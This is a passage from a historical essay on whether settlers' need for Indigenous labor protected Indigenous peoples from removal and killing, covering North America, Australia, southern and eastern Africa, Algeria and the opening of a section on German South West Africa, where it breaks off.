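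Georgia extended its laws over Cherokee territory. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that those laws had no force there, but President Andrew Jackson supported the state. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty that gave up the nation's eastern land, but the Cherokee government rejected it as invalid. The army nevertheless rounded up most of the Cherokee who remained in 1838 and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Historians often put the deaths on this "Trail of Tears" at about 4,000, though some estimates are twice as high.

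The government moved 80,000 people west, about 15,000 of them Cherokee, according to Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (Garamond Agency). The Atlantic's review of the book puts the total number of Indigenous deaths at more than 25,000. The Choctaw alone gave up about 11 million acres of land in 1830.

Congress budgeted $500,000 for Indian removal, but the federal government spent about $75 million, as the New York Times reported in *'Unworthy Republic' Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*. That was more than $900 for each person moved, at a time when the government sold land for $1.25 an acre. Taxpayers across the country paid for removal, and planters and speculators got the land.

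Northern and foreign investors also profited by financing companies that bought Indigenous land. Some speculators used debt, threats and impersonation to take farms from Creek families. Creek people refused to sell, appealed to Jackson and finally took up arms, and federal troops fought them. Saunt thinks removal would have happened quite differently without the financiers' money, though he doesn't regard them as its architects.

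*Financing Dispossession* (Saunt, 2019) describes the South's change "from indigenous farms to slave labor camps". Planters took land that Indigenous families were already farming and put enslaved people to work on it, so removal there was not a case of farmers replacing hunters who used the land less intensively.

### The Anishinaabe exception

Many Anishinaabeg, a group of related Great Lakes peoples that includes the Ojibwe, Odawa and Potawatomi, kept part of their homelands in Michigan, Wisconsin and Minnesota. The historian Michael Witgen, a citizen of the Red Cliff Band of Lake Superior Ojibwe, explains how in *Seeing Red*. As The New York Review of Books summarizes his argument, traders in the region needed Indigenous hunters for their skill and knowledge of the country, so there was less pressure to remove them. Settlers also remained a minority well into the nineteenth century.

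The Minnesota Historical Society's *The Fur Trade* gives several reasons for the trade's collapse in Minnesota by the 1840s, including changes in fashion, cheaper materials for hats, and treaties that had reduced Dakota and Ojibwe hunting grounds. This complicates the before-and-after test, because the loss of land was partly a cause of the trade's decline and not only a result of it.

But Witgen found that traders had discovered another way to profit from Indigenous people. When the Ojibwe ceded land, the government promised them yearly payments, or annuities, and much of the money went to local merchants. Under an 1837 treaty, the United States agreed to pay $30,500 a year for twenty years. Only $9,500 was cash. The rest was $19,000 in goods and $2,000 in provisions, which white traders supplied. The arrangement also gave two leading merchants $25,000 and $28,000. Witgen calls this a "political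 economy of plunder". It took most of the Anishinaabeg's land but gave their white neighbors a reason to want them nearby.

In 1850 President Zachary Taylor ordered the Lake Superior Ojibwe to leave the land they had ceded. Officials in Minnesota wanted the Ojibwe's annuity money spent in their territory, so they moved that year's payment to Sandy Lake, about 500 miles away. The territorial governor, Alexander Ramsey, planned to delay it to "interpose obstacles to a return", according to a letter quoted in MNopedia's *Sandy Lake Tragedy*. About 3,000 people made the journey late in the autumn and found neither money nor food. Some 400 died as a result, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Ojibwe Court Case*.

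White residents around Lake Superior wrote letters and signed petitions against the removal. Witgen thinks they worried more about their income than about the Ojibwe. In 1852 the Ojibwe leader Gichi-Bizhiki, also known as Chief Buffalo, took a petition to Washington, although officials tried several times to turn him back. President Millard Fillmore, who recognized some of the signers' names, canceled the order. A treaty two years later created permanent reservations in Wisconsin.

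Low demand for their land also helped some Indigenous people avoid removal. In 1842 American negotiators told the Ojibwe that it was "too cold up here for farming" and that the government wanted only pine and minerals. In Michigan, just 651 of about 8,000 Indigenous people had moved west by the time the government stopped pressing them to go. Some had saved their annuities and bought land of their own. Carlos and colleagues think Indigenous people in Michigan resisted more successfully than those in Georgia probably because fewer settlers wanted their land.

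The Potawatomi of northern Indiana had also sold furs and received annuities, and merchants had profited from both. But they lived on good farmland, and in 1838 armed men marched more than 800 of them to Kansas. The income traders earned from Indigenous customers seems to have protected those customers where farmers had little use for the land, but much less where farmers wanted it.

### Western Canada

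In western Canada, the fur trade remained the main business for longer. The Hudson's Bay Company merged with its chief rival in 1821 and was almost the only buyer of furs in the region until the late 1840s. It depended on Cree and other Indigenous hunters for pelts, and on Indigenous suppliers for pemmican, the mixture of dried meat and fat that fed its workers. It had little reason to encourage farmers, who would have driven away the game.

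In 1870 the company transferred its territory to the new Canadian government, which wanted settlers. Prairie land was also becoming more valuable. Friesen (1988), in *Imports and Exports in the Manitoba Economy 1870-1890*, dates the rise of a worldwide market in farm products to between the 1860s and 1914. In the decades after 1870, Canada signed treaties with the prairie nations and confined most of their people to reserves, while settlers took the farmland.

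Displacement came later in Canada than in the United States, but it came once the land was worth more to farmers than to fur traders. Canada also had fewer settlers and a different system of law, so the longer fur trade may not explain the whole delay. Differences within Canada are better evidence of the fur trade's effect. In the northern forests, where few crops would grow, many Cree and Dene families kept hunting and selling furs to the company well into the twentieth century.

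## Why were Aboriginal Australians driven off their land, and where was their labor wanted?

British colonists in southeastern Australia had no equivalent of the fur trade and wanted little that Aboriginal people could sell them. Convicts already did much of the work. Britain transported about 160,000 convicts to Australia between 1788 and 1868. The 1828 census of New South Wales, which left out Aboriginal people, counted 36,598 people, of whom 15,728 were convicts. The government assigned many convicts to private employers, who had to feed and clothe them but did not have to pay them a regular wage. An Aboriginal worker on rations would have cost about as much and could have escaped more easily.

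Wool production needed a lot of land but few workers, since one shepherd could watch several hundred sheep. In 1829 the governor limited settlement to nineteen counties around Sydney, but graziers known as squatters drove their flocks past the boundary. From 1836 the government sold the squatters yearly licenses for £10. Victoria, which had no permanent British settlement until 1834, had about 6 million sheep and 77,000 colonists by 1851. The sheep ate the murnong, a yam that had been a staple food there, which made it hard for Aboriginal people to keep living alongside the flocks.

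Colonists employed some Aboriginal people as guides, servants and sheep washers. When the gold rush of 1851 drew shepherds away, many stations (large grazing properties) hired Aboriginal people to replace them. But by then squatters had taken most of Victoria's grassland, and fences soon made most shepherds unnecessary.

### Terra nullius

Britain never recognized a treaty with any Aboriginal people. Under English law, a country that Britain had conquered or acquired by treaty kept its existing laws until the new ruler changed them, while settlers in a "desert uninhabited" country brought English law with them. Britain classed New South Wales as uninhabited, although it knew that people lived there. As late as 1889, its highest court for colonial appeals described the early colony as "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law."

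One justification was that Europeans had a right to cultivate land that its inhabitants had left uncultivated. (Most squatters did not cultivate it either.)

Officials ignored Aboriginal ownership for a century without using the phrase "terra nullius." Ford and Clemens (2019) note that the phrase appears nowhere in the records of colonial administration, from James Cook's secret instructions of 1768 to the act that created the Australian constitution in 1900. It entered wider use in English only toward the end of the nineteenth century.

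One colonist, a Tasmanian grazier named John Batman, did try to buy land. In 1835 he made an agreement with eight Wurundjeri leaders for about 2,000 square kilometers around what is now Melbourne and another 400 around Geelong. He gave them blankets, knives, tomahawks, scissors, mirrors, flour and clothing, according to Victorian Collections, an online museum catalog, and promised a yearly payment. The Wurundjeri may have thought they were only letting him visit or stay for a time.

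That August, Governor Richard Bourke overrode the agreement with a proclamation against anyone who occupied land without the government's authority. According to the online encyclopedia eMelbourne, officials worried about the cost of settlements spreading beyond their control and argued that only the Crown could buy land from Aboriginal people. An exclusive right to buy implies that Aboriginal people had land to sell, which is odd if the land belonged to no one. But officials never had to decide whether the Wurundjeri owned the land. The proclamation did not keep settlers out, and the government opened the district to them the following year.

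The law changed only in 1992, when the High Court of Australia recognized native title by six votes to one in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*. The case concerned the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, where the Meriam people had farmed family gardens for generations. The court could have ruled for the Meriam on the narrow ground that they were gardeners, but it refused to rank peoples by their "social organization" and rejected the old doctrine for the mainland too.

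The ruling did not affect most settlers' property. The judges did not question British sovereignty, and they accepted that the Crown could extinguish native title by granting the land to someone else.

The doctrine of terra nullius, which allowed colonists to take land without paying for it, had applied to both the Meriam and the Wurundjeri, yet the Meriam stayed on their land. Queensland annexed their islands in 1879 mainly to control shipping and fisheries. The islands cover only about 9 square kilometers, and the government reserved the largest island for its inhabitants and removed trespassers at their request. Whether colonists used the doctrine to take land depended on whether they wanted the land.

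### How frontier violence worked

Graziers took the riverbanks and waterholes first, because their animals had to drink. Aboriginal people needed the same water and were losing much of their food to the sheep and cattle, so they speared livestock, sometimes to eat and sometimes to drive the settlers out. Settlers then formed armed parties and attacked whatever camp they found. Some survivors retaliated, and others came to the stations for food.

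The University of Newcastle's *Introduction* to its map of frontier massacres classifies each massacre as a reprisal or an "opportunity". Reprisals followed a particular event, such as the killing of a colonist or the theft of a sheep. Opportunity massacres included attacks to clear an area before setting up a station or to keep people away from a waterhole. Soldiers, police or other agents of government took part in about half of the massacres.

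In Tasmania most of the killing happened in the 1820s, as sheep farms spread across the island's open grasslands. Aboriginal people fought back, and by the mid-1830s the government had moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to an island in Bass Strait, where many died. Seal hunters on other islands in the strait had already taken Aboriginal women, often by force, and relied on their skill at catching seals and birds. The sealers' need for labor kept some of these women alive, though as captives. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today are descended from the women the sealers took.

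Queensland's Native Police, a special force for frontier fighting, operated for about 80 years from 1849. Units of six to fifteen Aboriginal troopers served under white officers, usually far from their own country, among people they regarded as strangers or enemies. Some joined under threat or to shorten a prison sentence. The Conversation's *Our mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland* reports that settlers often called in the force after losing livestock, and that its arrival set off a series of reprisals. Officers reported killings as "dispersals".

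Colonists in Queensland therefore did need some Aboriginal labor during the conquest, but they used it to remove other Aboriginal people.

### Counting the dead

The final version of the Newcastle map lists 438 massacres between 1788 and 1930 that killed at least 10,657 people, almost all of them Aboriginal. The map counts only operations in which attackers killed six or more relatively undefended people. The researchers chose six partly because many Aboriginal groups had about twenty members, so losing six could leave the rest unable to feed or defend themselves.

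The researchers required evidence for each massacre, from sources such as newspapers, police reports, diaries and Aboriginal accounts, and graded it from one to three stars. If a source gave a range of six to ten deaths, they counted six. The previous version had fewer massacres but about 600 more deaths, because the researchers later reduced some very high figures based on weak evidence.

The map's data show about 3,300 Aboriginal deaths in Queensland. Evans and Ørsted-Jensen (2014), in *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, tried to estimate unrecorded deaths as well. They estimated that the Native Police killed about 41,000 people between 1859 and 1897, based on the number of Native Police camps, how long each one lasted, how often patrols went out, how often patrols clashed with Aboriginal people and how many died in each clash. Adding killings by settlers and deaths in other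 years brought their total to about 65,180, nearly twenty times the map's figure.

This method is very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten camps each lasted ten years, and that each camp's patrols had four clashes a year, with an average of ten deaths per clash. The total would be 4,000 deaths. If the surviving reports describe unusually deadly clashes and the true average was five deaths per clash, the total would be 2,000.

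Researchers writing in The Conversation later found that Native Police camps lasted 13 years on average, not the seven that Evans and Ørsted-Jensen had assumed, and suggested that the force might have killed more than 60,000 people. But a camp may have had fewer clashes in its later years, once the police had broken local resistance.

Mark Finnane and Jonathan Richards consider such calculations unreliable. According to the Harry Gentle Resource Centre's *Speculating about genocide*, they found errors in the counting and thought the new studies had underestimated how unrepresentative the surviving records are. Very few patrol reports survive. Finnane and Richards do not deny that large-scale killing occurred. In an essay for Queensland State Archives' *Queensland Frontier Wars*, Richards writes that the Native Police existed solely to violently eliminate Indigenous resistance to settlement.

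The true death toll for Queensland is probably well above 3,300, since the map leaves out every killing of fewer than six people and every massacre that left no evidence. But the records are too poor to show whether the toll was closer to 20,000 or 60,000.

Keith Windschuttle made a more sweeping objection in a 2002 book about Tasmania, arguing that historians had exaggerated frontier killing and misused their sources. He found credible evidence for only about 120 killings of Aboriginal Tasmanians by colonists, and he blamed most of the population's decline on disease. Other historians replied that he had treated a lack of records as evidence that people had not been killed, though killers had good reason not to write anything down.

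Windschuttle found some errors in footnotes, including those of Lyndall Ryan, who later led the Newcastle project. The map addresses part of his criticism by including the published evidence for each massacre. It records 478 deaths in Tasmania, about four times his figure, even though it excludes smaller killings.

### Cattle stations and pearling boats

Cattle stations spread across northern Australia in the later nineteenth century. Few white workers wanted to live there, and herding cattle over huge unfenced areas took skilled riders who knew where to find water. *The 'freeing' of unfree labour* (2001) describes how cattlemen in the Northern Territory took land by violence and then relied on the survivors to work it. Stations needed few workers in the wet season, so Aboriginal workers could use that time to travel and hold ceremonies on their own country.

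Thalia Anthony argues that this need for labor led station owners to tolerate Aboriginal interests in land. She cites the anthropologists Ronald and Catherine Berndt, who in 1946 compared the larger stations to a feudal estate. Aboriginal people could stay even if they did not work, but only "on sufferance". Owners who wanted to keep a stockman generally had to let his relatives live there too.

Employers paid Aboriginal workers very little, and the state helped keep their wages low. Skyring (2009), a historian who had prepared evidence for the Aboriginal Legal Service, found that for decades workers in the Kimberley region of Western Australia received only food, clothing and tobacco, and those who left faced legal punishment. In 1925 the state official responsible for Aboriginal people called this system "semi-slavery". By 1951 most Aboriginal stockmen earned about 15 shillings a week,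 7 percent of the top award rate (the legal wage for other workers), which saved the station about £500 a year per man.

Cheap labor also helped settlers hold on to the land. De Plevitz (1998) argues that it kept some Queensland stations in business when their owners might otherwise have had to give up their leases.

In pearling, the demand for labor also took people away from their country. From the 1860s, pearlers in the northwest kidnapped Aboriginal men and women and forced them to dive without equipment. When diving suits came into use in the 1880s, the industry turned mostly to workers from Asia. In the Torres Strait, raiders seized women from the Murray Islands in the 1860s and killed some of the Meriam people. As on Hispaniola, employers who could seize replacements had little reason to look after their workers.

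### Did killing fall once colonists needed workers?

The University of Newcastle's *Statistics* give the number of massacres in each decade, from a slightly earlier version of the map's data:

| Decade | Victoria | Queensland | Northern Territory | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 34 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 1850s | 4 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1860s | 0 | 33 | 1 | 4 |
| 1870s | 0 | 27 | 16 | 0 |
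| 1880s | 0 | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| 1890s | 0 | 3 | 25 | 20 |
| 1900s | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1910s | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 1920s | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In Victoria, the Northern Territory and Western Australia, massacres declined once colonists controlled the land and had killed or subdued most of the people who resisted. Massacres in the Northern Territory and Western Australia fell from 45 in the 1890s to 9 in the 1900s, by which time many stations depended on Aboriginal workers. That dependence may have protected people, but massacres fell even faster in Victoria, where settlers had much less need for Aboriginal labor.

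Massacres also continued longest in the north, where Aboriginal labor was most valuable. In 1928, after a Warlpiri man killed a dingo trapper near Coniston cattle station in the Northern Territory, a police party shot at least 31 people, and probably many more. The station employed Aboriginal people. Colonists could value the workers on a station and still kill people who lived outside it.

Labor seems to have made more difference to where the survivors lived. In much of the south, governments moved them to reserves and missions, whereas in the north many stayed on or near their own country for another two or three generations.

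### Equal wages and eviction

In 1965 the North Australian Workers Union asked the Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, the national wage tribunal, to extend the award in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal stockmen, whom it excluded. Most earned no more than about a fifth of what other workers did, according to the National Museum of Australia's *North Australian Workers Union test case*. The commission heard no Aboriginal witnesses. In March 1966 it ruled for equal wages but delayed them until December 1968, partly so that employers could arrange for the stockmen's "replacement by white labour if necessary".

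In April, 80 Aboriginal workers walked off Newcastle Waters station rather than wait, according to the Australian Trade Union Institute's *The long campaign by Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander workers* (2021). In August, about 200 Gurindji workers and their families left Wave Hill station. They objected to their living conditions and white stockmen's treatment of Aboriginal women as well as their pay, and they soon asked for their land back.

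A similar ruling brought equal wages to the Kimberley from December 1968. Aboriginal men there had been earning $6 to $20 a week, while the award wage came to about $30 after a deduction for food and lodging. A station that had paid ten men $12 each could now hire only four for the same money. Some stations kept their younger, skilled workers and sent everyone else away. In January 1969 managers from Christmas Creek station unloaded truckloads of people at Fitzroy Crossing, where they lived in a squalid camp. According to the teachers' union SSTUWA, cattle stations turned to motor vehicles and never again employed Aboriginal people in large numbers.

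The owners evicted Aboriginal families who had lived on the land for generations soon after it became expensive to employ them. The owners already held the leases and had no settlers waiting to move in, so the evictions are some of the clearest evidence that Aboriginal people had been able to stay because owners wanted their labor.

Skyring objects to blaming equal wages alone, because the stations lost two other subsidies at about the same time. Since 1960 many stations had been keeping most of the government pensions meant for elderly Aboriginal residents, and investigators were now looking into the practice. In 1969 the state also raised the very low rents on grazing land by 300 percent. But the pensions support the broader point that people's security depended on how much money they brought in. Elderly people who could no longer work were still profitable to the station through their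 pensions, and they became an expense when owners could no longer count on taking that money.

The stations had little economic use for the evicted families, but the government kept them from starving, and some later got land back. In 1975 the government returned part of the Wave Hill area to the Gurindji. A law passed the next year let Aboriginal people claim other land in the Northern Territory, and they now own about half of the Territory. Station work had helped some families stay close enough to their country to prove their connection to it, but they won the land through strikes, courts and Parliament after most stations had stopped needing their labor.

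## What happened where settlers took the land but needed the workers?

A cattle station in northern Australia could run on a few dozen Aboriginal workers. In South Africa, Southern Rhodesia, Kenya and Algeria, settlers' farms and mines came to need hundreds of thousands of workers, most of them from peoples whose land settlers had taken. Mosley, in *The Settler Economies*, gives these figures for 1960:

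| | European share of population | Land that Europeans owned or had reserved for them |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1.0% | 7% |
| Southern Rhodesia | 7.1% | 49% |
| Algeria (without the Sahara) | 11.8% | 14% |
| South Africa | 19.4% | 87% |

In Kenya and Algeria, the settlers' smaller share included much of the best farmland.

Settlers in all four colonies wanted land but kept the native population for generations. This counts against Wolfe's argument, as Kelley pointed out about South Africa, but refutes it only if the settlers could have removed the whole native population and chose not to. Beinart and Dubow (1995), in *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa*, doubt that white South Africans could have. European diseases had not devastated most African peoples there, who also had a more secure food supply than the Khoisan because they both herded and farmed. In 1910, after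 250 years of settlement, white people were only a little over a fifth of the population. Africans' numbers may have protected them as much as the settlers' need for workers did.

### How farmers became workers

Conquest did not automatically give settlers a workforce, because African families could feed themselves and many earned cash by selling food. In a 1972 article, the historian Colin Bundy described African farmers in the eastern Cape who bought plows and sold grain and wool in the later nineteenth century. The historian Jack Lewis later objected that only a minority ever produced much to sell. But even a modest farm gave a family an alternative to wage work, which was the problem Domar described. Colonial governments took that alternative away by several means, in an order that varied from place to place.

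The first method was to take land. In Southern Rhodesia, the British South Africa Company, which governed the colony until 1923, disposed of 16 million acres, a sixth of the country, between 1890 and 1896. In Kenya, Africans were at first willing to sell some land for cash. A Scottish mission near what is now Nairobi paid 8.50 shillings an acre in 1898. The government banned such sales in 1902. After that, it paid Africans at most 2.66 shillings an acre, and sometimes nothing, for land it declared its own. Officials in both colonies marked out reserves for Africans that excluded land Europeans already occupied or might want later.

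South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 stopped Africans from buying or renting land outside listed reserves, which covered about 7 percent of the country. Parliament agreed in 1936 to raise the share to about 13 percent. Southern Rhodesia's Land Apportionment Act of 1930 set aside 49 million acres, about half the country, for Europeans, who were then under 5 percent of the population. Africans could buy land only in separate areas totaling 7.4 million acres. A land commission had interviewed 1,753 Africans in 1925, and only eight opposed dividing the land by race. Mosley explains that Africans expected to lose even more if they had to compete with Europeans in an open market.

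Taxes payable only in cash forced people to earn money. The Cape Colony went further with the Glen Grey Act of 1894, which taxed men in one district ten shillings a year unless they had worked outside it for three months. Officials could hardly collect this labor tax, and the colony repealed it in 1905. Kenya's ordinary hut and poll tax was 12 shillings from 1922, and two years later the lowest-paid workers at the Magadi soda works earned 13 shillings a month. The tax took about a month of their pay, or more from a man with several huts. It could push a man into a job for a few weeks but not keep him there all year, and he could avoid the job altogether if he had crops to sell.

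Governments also restricted what Africans could sell. Settlers had reason to fear competition, because African farmers could nearly always grow food more cheaply than settlers could. Southern Rhodesia's Maize Control Acts of 1931 and 1934 divided maize sales between the home market and exports, which paid less, and gave white farmers most of the home market. Kenya kept Africans from growing arabica coffee until the 1930s, and in most places until the 1950s.

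Many Africans avoided wage work by renting from white landowners who did not farm. One settler calculated that a landowner with forty tenants paying £2 each collected £80 a year, on a farm that might sell for only £400. White farmers who wanted laborers resented these arrangements. A Southern Rhodesian law of 1908 charged absentee owners five shillings a year for each African man on their land, compared with one shilling for owners who lived there. The Natives Land Act banned sharecropping in the Orange Free State but let Africans stay on white farms as laborers.

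Passes made it harder for workers to leave. From about 1920 every African man in Kenya had to carry a kipande, a paper with his fingerprints and a record of his jobs and wages, usually in a metal case around his neck. If he left before his employer signed him off, the police could trace him and a court could punish him. South Africa's pass laws kept many farm workers and miners from looking for better-paid jobs in the towns. In Domar's terms, passes meant that employers did not have to bid against one another for workers.

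### Did politics create the supply of workers?

Many economists explained African labor migration with W. Arthur Lewis's model, in which poor farmers have so little to do at home that employers can hire as many as they like at a low, constant wage. The Italian economist Giovanni Arrighi, who taught in Rhodesia in the 1960s, thought this got the history wrong. In *The Political Economy of Rhodesia*, he asked how far economic interests explained the country's politics. In a 1970 article, he argued that politics had created the cheap labor.

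In Arrighi's account, Africans could at first usually earn cash with less effort by selling crops than by working in a mine. Settlers then took land near the railways and markets, the government imposed taxes, and landlords charged rent. A growing population also had to farm poorer soil. Each change raised the effort it took to earn a pound from crops, until working for wages was easier. By the 1930s, he thought, employers could get all the workers they wanted without raising pay.

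Clarke (1976) thought Arrighi had largely succeeded in showing that political pressure was crucial, but had not moved far enough away from Lewis's model. Mosley objected that hardly anyone had checked the wages, so he collected them, using officials' estimates for the years before 1945. The table shows what they could buy, with 1914 set at 100:

| | 1921 | 1930 | 1939 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
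| Southern Rhodesia, farms and mines | 41 | 82 | 95 | 122 |
| Kenya, farms and government | 35 | 80 | 103 | 123 |

Wages rose during the 1930s, when Arrighi's account implies that they should have stayed flat. They also tended to rise when employers were short of workers, though Mosley could check this for only a few years.

Mosley also found no long-run decline in African farming. In his figures for Southern Rhodesia, however, grain output fell from an average of about 3.4 bags per person in the 1920s to 2.7 in the 1930s. Officials probably undercounted Africans in the earlier years, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

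Arrighi seems to have exaggerated how completely African farming failed, but Mosley's figures do not show that workers did well. After four decades of economic growth, an African worker's wage bought only about a fifth more than in 1914. The economist Francis Wilson found that Black miners' real wages in South Africa's gold mines were no higher in 1969 than in 1911.

### Did the reserves keep wages down?

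The anti-apartheid activist Harold Wolpe offered a reason for this in a 1972 article that Beinart and Dubow reprint. He argued that the reserves let mines pay workers less than their families needed to live on. Mines recruited men for about a year at a time, while their families stayed in the reserves. Suppose a family needs 100 a year (the numbers are invented). If the whole family lives in town, an employer has to pay at least 100. If the wife grows food worth 40 in a reserve, where relatives also care for the old and the sick, the employer can pay 60 and the family will still survive.

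Mine owners described the system in much the same way. In 1944 their association, the Chamber of Mines, told a government commission that the system depended on men going home after each contract. This let the mines hire "unskilled labour at a rate less than ordinarily paid in industry".

For this to work, reserve farming had to be neither too good nor too bad. If the family could grow all it needed, the man would not have to leave. If it could grow only a tenth, the employer would have to pay for the rest or see the family go hungry. Wolpe therefore noted that the Natives Land Act also stopped white people from buying land inside the reserves, which others had mostly overlooked. The Glen Grey Act and later rules allowed each man only one plot, which made it harder for a few rich African farmers to buy out the rest.

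In Domar's model, however, reserves should push wages up, because a family that grows some of its own food can hold out longer for better pay. Reserves could keep wages down only if workers had few employers to choose from and could not easily leave. South Africa's mines met both conditions, since they recruited jointly, agreed on limits to Black miners' pay and relied on the pass laws. The reserves may therefore have kept families alive on wages that coercion held down.

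Wolpe thought that farming in the reserves had begun to fail by the 1920s, and that apartheid, which the National Party introduced after 1948, was an attempt to keep labor cheap without that farming. Simkins tested the claim of decline in *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969*. Wolpe had cited a fall in the reserves' maize crop from 3.7 million bags in 1934 to 1.2 million in 1936, but the crop was back to 3.0 million by 1939, which looks more like a bad harvest than a collapse. In a version of the study published in 1981, Simkins concluded that output per person held up until the mid-1950s and then fell quickly. If he was right, apartheid began before the collapse that Wolpe used to explain it. But output per person is an average, and in the late 1940s nearly a third of families in the Ciskei reserve had no land to plow, so the reserve was already doing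 little to feed them.

Beinart and Dubow summarize a different objection from historians of African societies, who argued that Africans also helped shape the migrant labor system that suited the mines. Some chiefs had sent young men to the mines before colonial rule reached them, partly to buy guns. Later, families tried to make sure that men came home with their wages, and many men wanted to keep their land and cattle. The sociologist Belinda Bozzoli added that men had the power to make women stay behind and farm.

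Reserves were also older than the gold mines. In Natal, a weak British colonial government set land aside for Africans from the 1840s and ruled through chiefs because it could not govern or tax people otherwise. Officials first made this arrangement because Africans were too numerous and too well organized to displace, and employers later found another use for it.

### Algeria

In Algeria, most of the killing and much of the land seizure came before settlers had much use for Algerian workers. France took the city of Algiers in July 1830. By 1831 some 30,000 of its inhabitants were dead or in exile, according to MERIP's *Origins of the Algerian Proletariat* (1981). In the 1840s French columns burned crops, emptied grain stores and drove off herds to starve the supporters of Abd el-Kader, who led the resistance. In 1845 soldiers lit fires at the mouth of a cave in the Dahra hills and suffocated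 at least 500 people sheltering inside.

The demographer Kamel Kateb estimated that about 825,000 people died in Algeria between 1830 and 1872, a figure cited in Retronews' interview with a historian, *Première guerre d'Algérie 1830-1852* (2025). The historian estimates that the main Algerian armies lost about 10,000 men, so the great majority of the dead were civilians.

Estimates of Algeria's population loss depend heavily on the figure used for 1830. France counted about 2.1 million Algerians in 1872, but nobody had counted them in 1830, and estimates for that year run from under 2 million to more than 4 million. A starting population of 3.5 million implies a 40 percent fall by 1872, while 2 million implies no fall, although many people still died.

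The later figures are more reliable. The population was about 2.6 million in 1866 and fell by around half a million in the next six years, mostly because of famine and epidemics in 1867–68, when there was little fighting. Some scholars mainly blame drought, while others mainly blame colonial rule, arguing that people who had lost their best land and grain stores could no longer survive a bad harvest.

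The historian in the Retronews interview rejects the word "genocide" for the conquest of Algeria, but *The Cambridge World History of Genocide* includes a chapter called *The Genocidal French Conquest of Algeria, 1830–1847*.

In Algeria, French officials drove some tribes off the plains and confined others to part of their land. After a large revolt in 1871 they confiscated about 450,000 hectares more, and an 1873 law made it easier for settlers to buy land that families or tribes had owned jointly. Around the same time, an insect called phylloxera was destroying vineyards in France. Settlers in Algeria planted vines to make up for the lost wine production, and vines need far more labor than wheat. Algerians who had lost their land did much of the work.

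The demand for labor in the vineyards came too late to explain why Algerians survived the conquest. Even in 1872 they outnumbered Europeans by about eight to one, and France never found enough migrants to replace them. The need for workers later gave settlers a reason to keep Algerians nearby, but not to treat them as equals. Ofrath (2017) describes how French politicians and lawyers used religion and ethnicity to exclude the Muslim majority from citizenship. Muslims could apply, but they usually had to give up Islamic family law, and few did.

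### Keeping the workers and expelling the citizens

In 1960 the native population was still a majority in all four colonies, from 68 percent in South Africa to 96 percent in Kenya. But it had lost much of its land, and for most of the colonial period it had little or no say in government. Income and property rules kept almost all Africans off the voters' roll in Southern Rhodesia. South Africa removed African voters in the Cape from the common roll in 1936, and Africans in Kenya could not elect members of the legislature until 1957.

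People whose labor settlers did not need could also lose their homes. After the Second World War, white farmers and new settlers in Southern Rhodesia wanted land where African families still lived as tenants. Between 1945 and 1951 the government moved more than 85,000 families who had not signed labor contracts, many of them to dry and distant districts. Kenya's colonial government moved perhaps 100,000 people, and some historians link these removals to the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s.

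South Africa tried to apply the same distinction to the whole country. In 1959 its government began turning the reserves into ten "homelands", or Bantustans, each for a particular African people. A law of 1970 made every Black South African a citizen of one of them, including people who had never been there. The government declared four of them independent between 1976 and 1981, and some 8 million people lost their South African citizenship. They could still work in South Africa, but as foreigners they had no claim to vote there.

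South Africa's apartheid government sorted Africans by whether employers could use them. A government circular of 1967 told officials to send Africans to the homelands once they were "no longer fit for work or superfluous in the labour market". It listed the old, widows and women with young children among the "non-productive". The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers, estimated that the government moved 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983. More than a million came from white-owned farms, where tractors and harvesters had begun to replace workers.

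At the same time, the government tried to keep workers within reach by encouraging companies to build factories along the homelands' borders. *Industrial Decentralisation and the Dynamics of Forced Labour in South Africa* (2008) describes this scheme as part of a strategy to maintain the supply of forced labor. Factories in the cities needed experienced workers who stayed, so officials let some Africans live there permanently while treating others as temporary migrants. The historian Deborah Posel, whose work Beinart and Dubow discuss, argues that the government never fully controlled where people went, partly because Africans resisted. No other country recognized the four new states, and many of their supposed citizens went on working in South African mines, factories and homes.

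## Why did colonizers in South West Africa and California destroy people whose labor they used?

Demand for Indigenous labor did not protect Indigenous people in German South West Africa or California. In neighboring South Africa, white employers wanted African workers so badly that governments built a system of taxes, passes and reserves to supply them. Employers in German South West Africa wanted workers too, but between 1904 and 1908 most of the Herero and about half of the Nama died in wars with the German army and in its prison camps. In California, ranchers had relied on Indigenous workers for decades before American settlers, militias and soldiers killed thousands of Indigenous people.

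### The Herero rising

Germany claimed South West Africa in 1884. Officials thought it was the only German colony with a climate suitable for settlers, as Zimmerer (2024) explains in *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*. In 1902 about 4,500 settlers lived there among some 200,000 Africans, according to *Genocide of the Herero and Nama in Namibia*.

The Herero lived mainly by herding cattle and had long resisted selling land outright. In 1897 rinderpest, a cattle disease, killed most of their herds, and some had to sell land or look for wage work. Traders sold the Herero goods on credit and took cattle when they could not pay. Settlers defrauded, raped and sometimes murdered Africans, and took more and more Herero land.

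On January 12, 1904, the Herero rose under their paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, and soon held most of the colony's center. They killed 123 Germans in the first raids, by Zimmerer's count, but their leaders had ordered them to spare women, children and missionaries. When Governor Theodor Leutwein wrote to ask why Maharero had gone to war, the chief blamed the traders and a German lieutenant named Zürn, according to a settler's diary quoted in Erichsen's *The angel of death has descended violently among them* (2005).

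Leutwein wanted to turn Africans into a class of workers for the settlers. In February 1904 he warned Berlin against people who wanted the Herero annihilated. He doubted that anyone could exterminate sixty or seventy thousand people, and he thought the colony needed them as small-scale cattle breeders "and particularly as labourers". But he also wanted them "politically dead", disarmed and confined to reservations with barely enough land. The need for labor gave him a reason to keep the Herero alive, but not to preserve their society.

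Most Herero still lived largely off their own cattle in 1904, so the Germans valued them more as potential workers than as current ones.

### The extermination order

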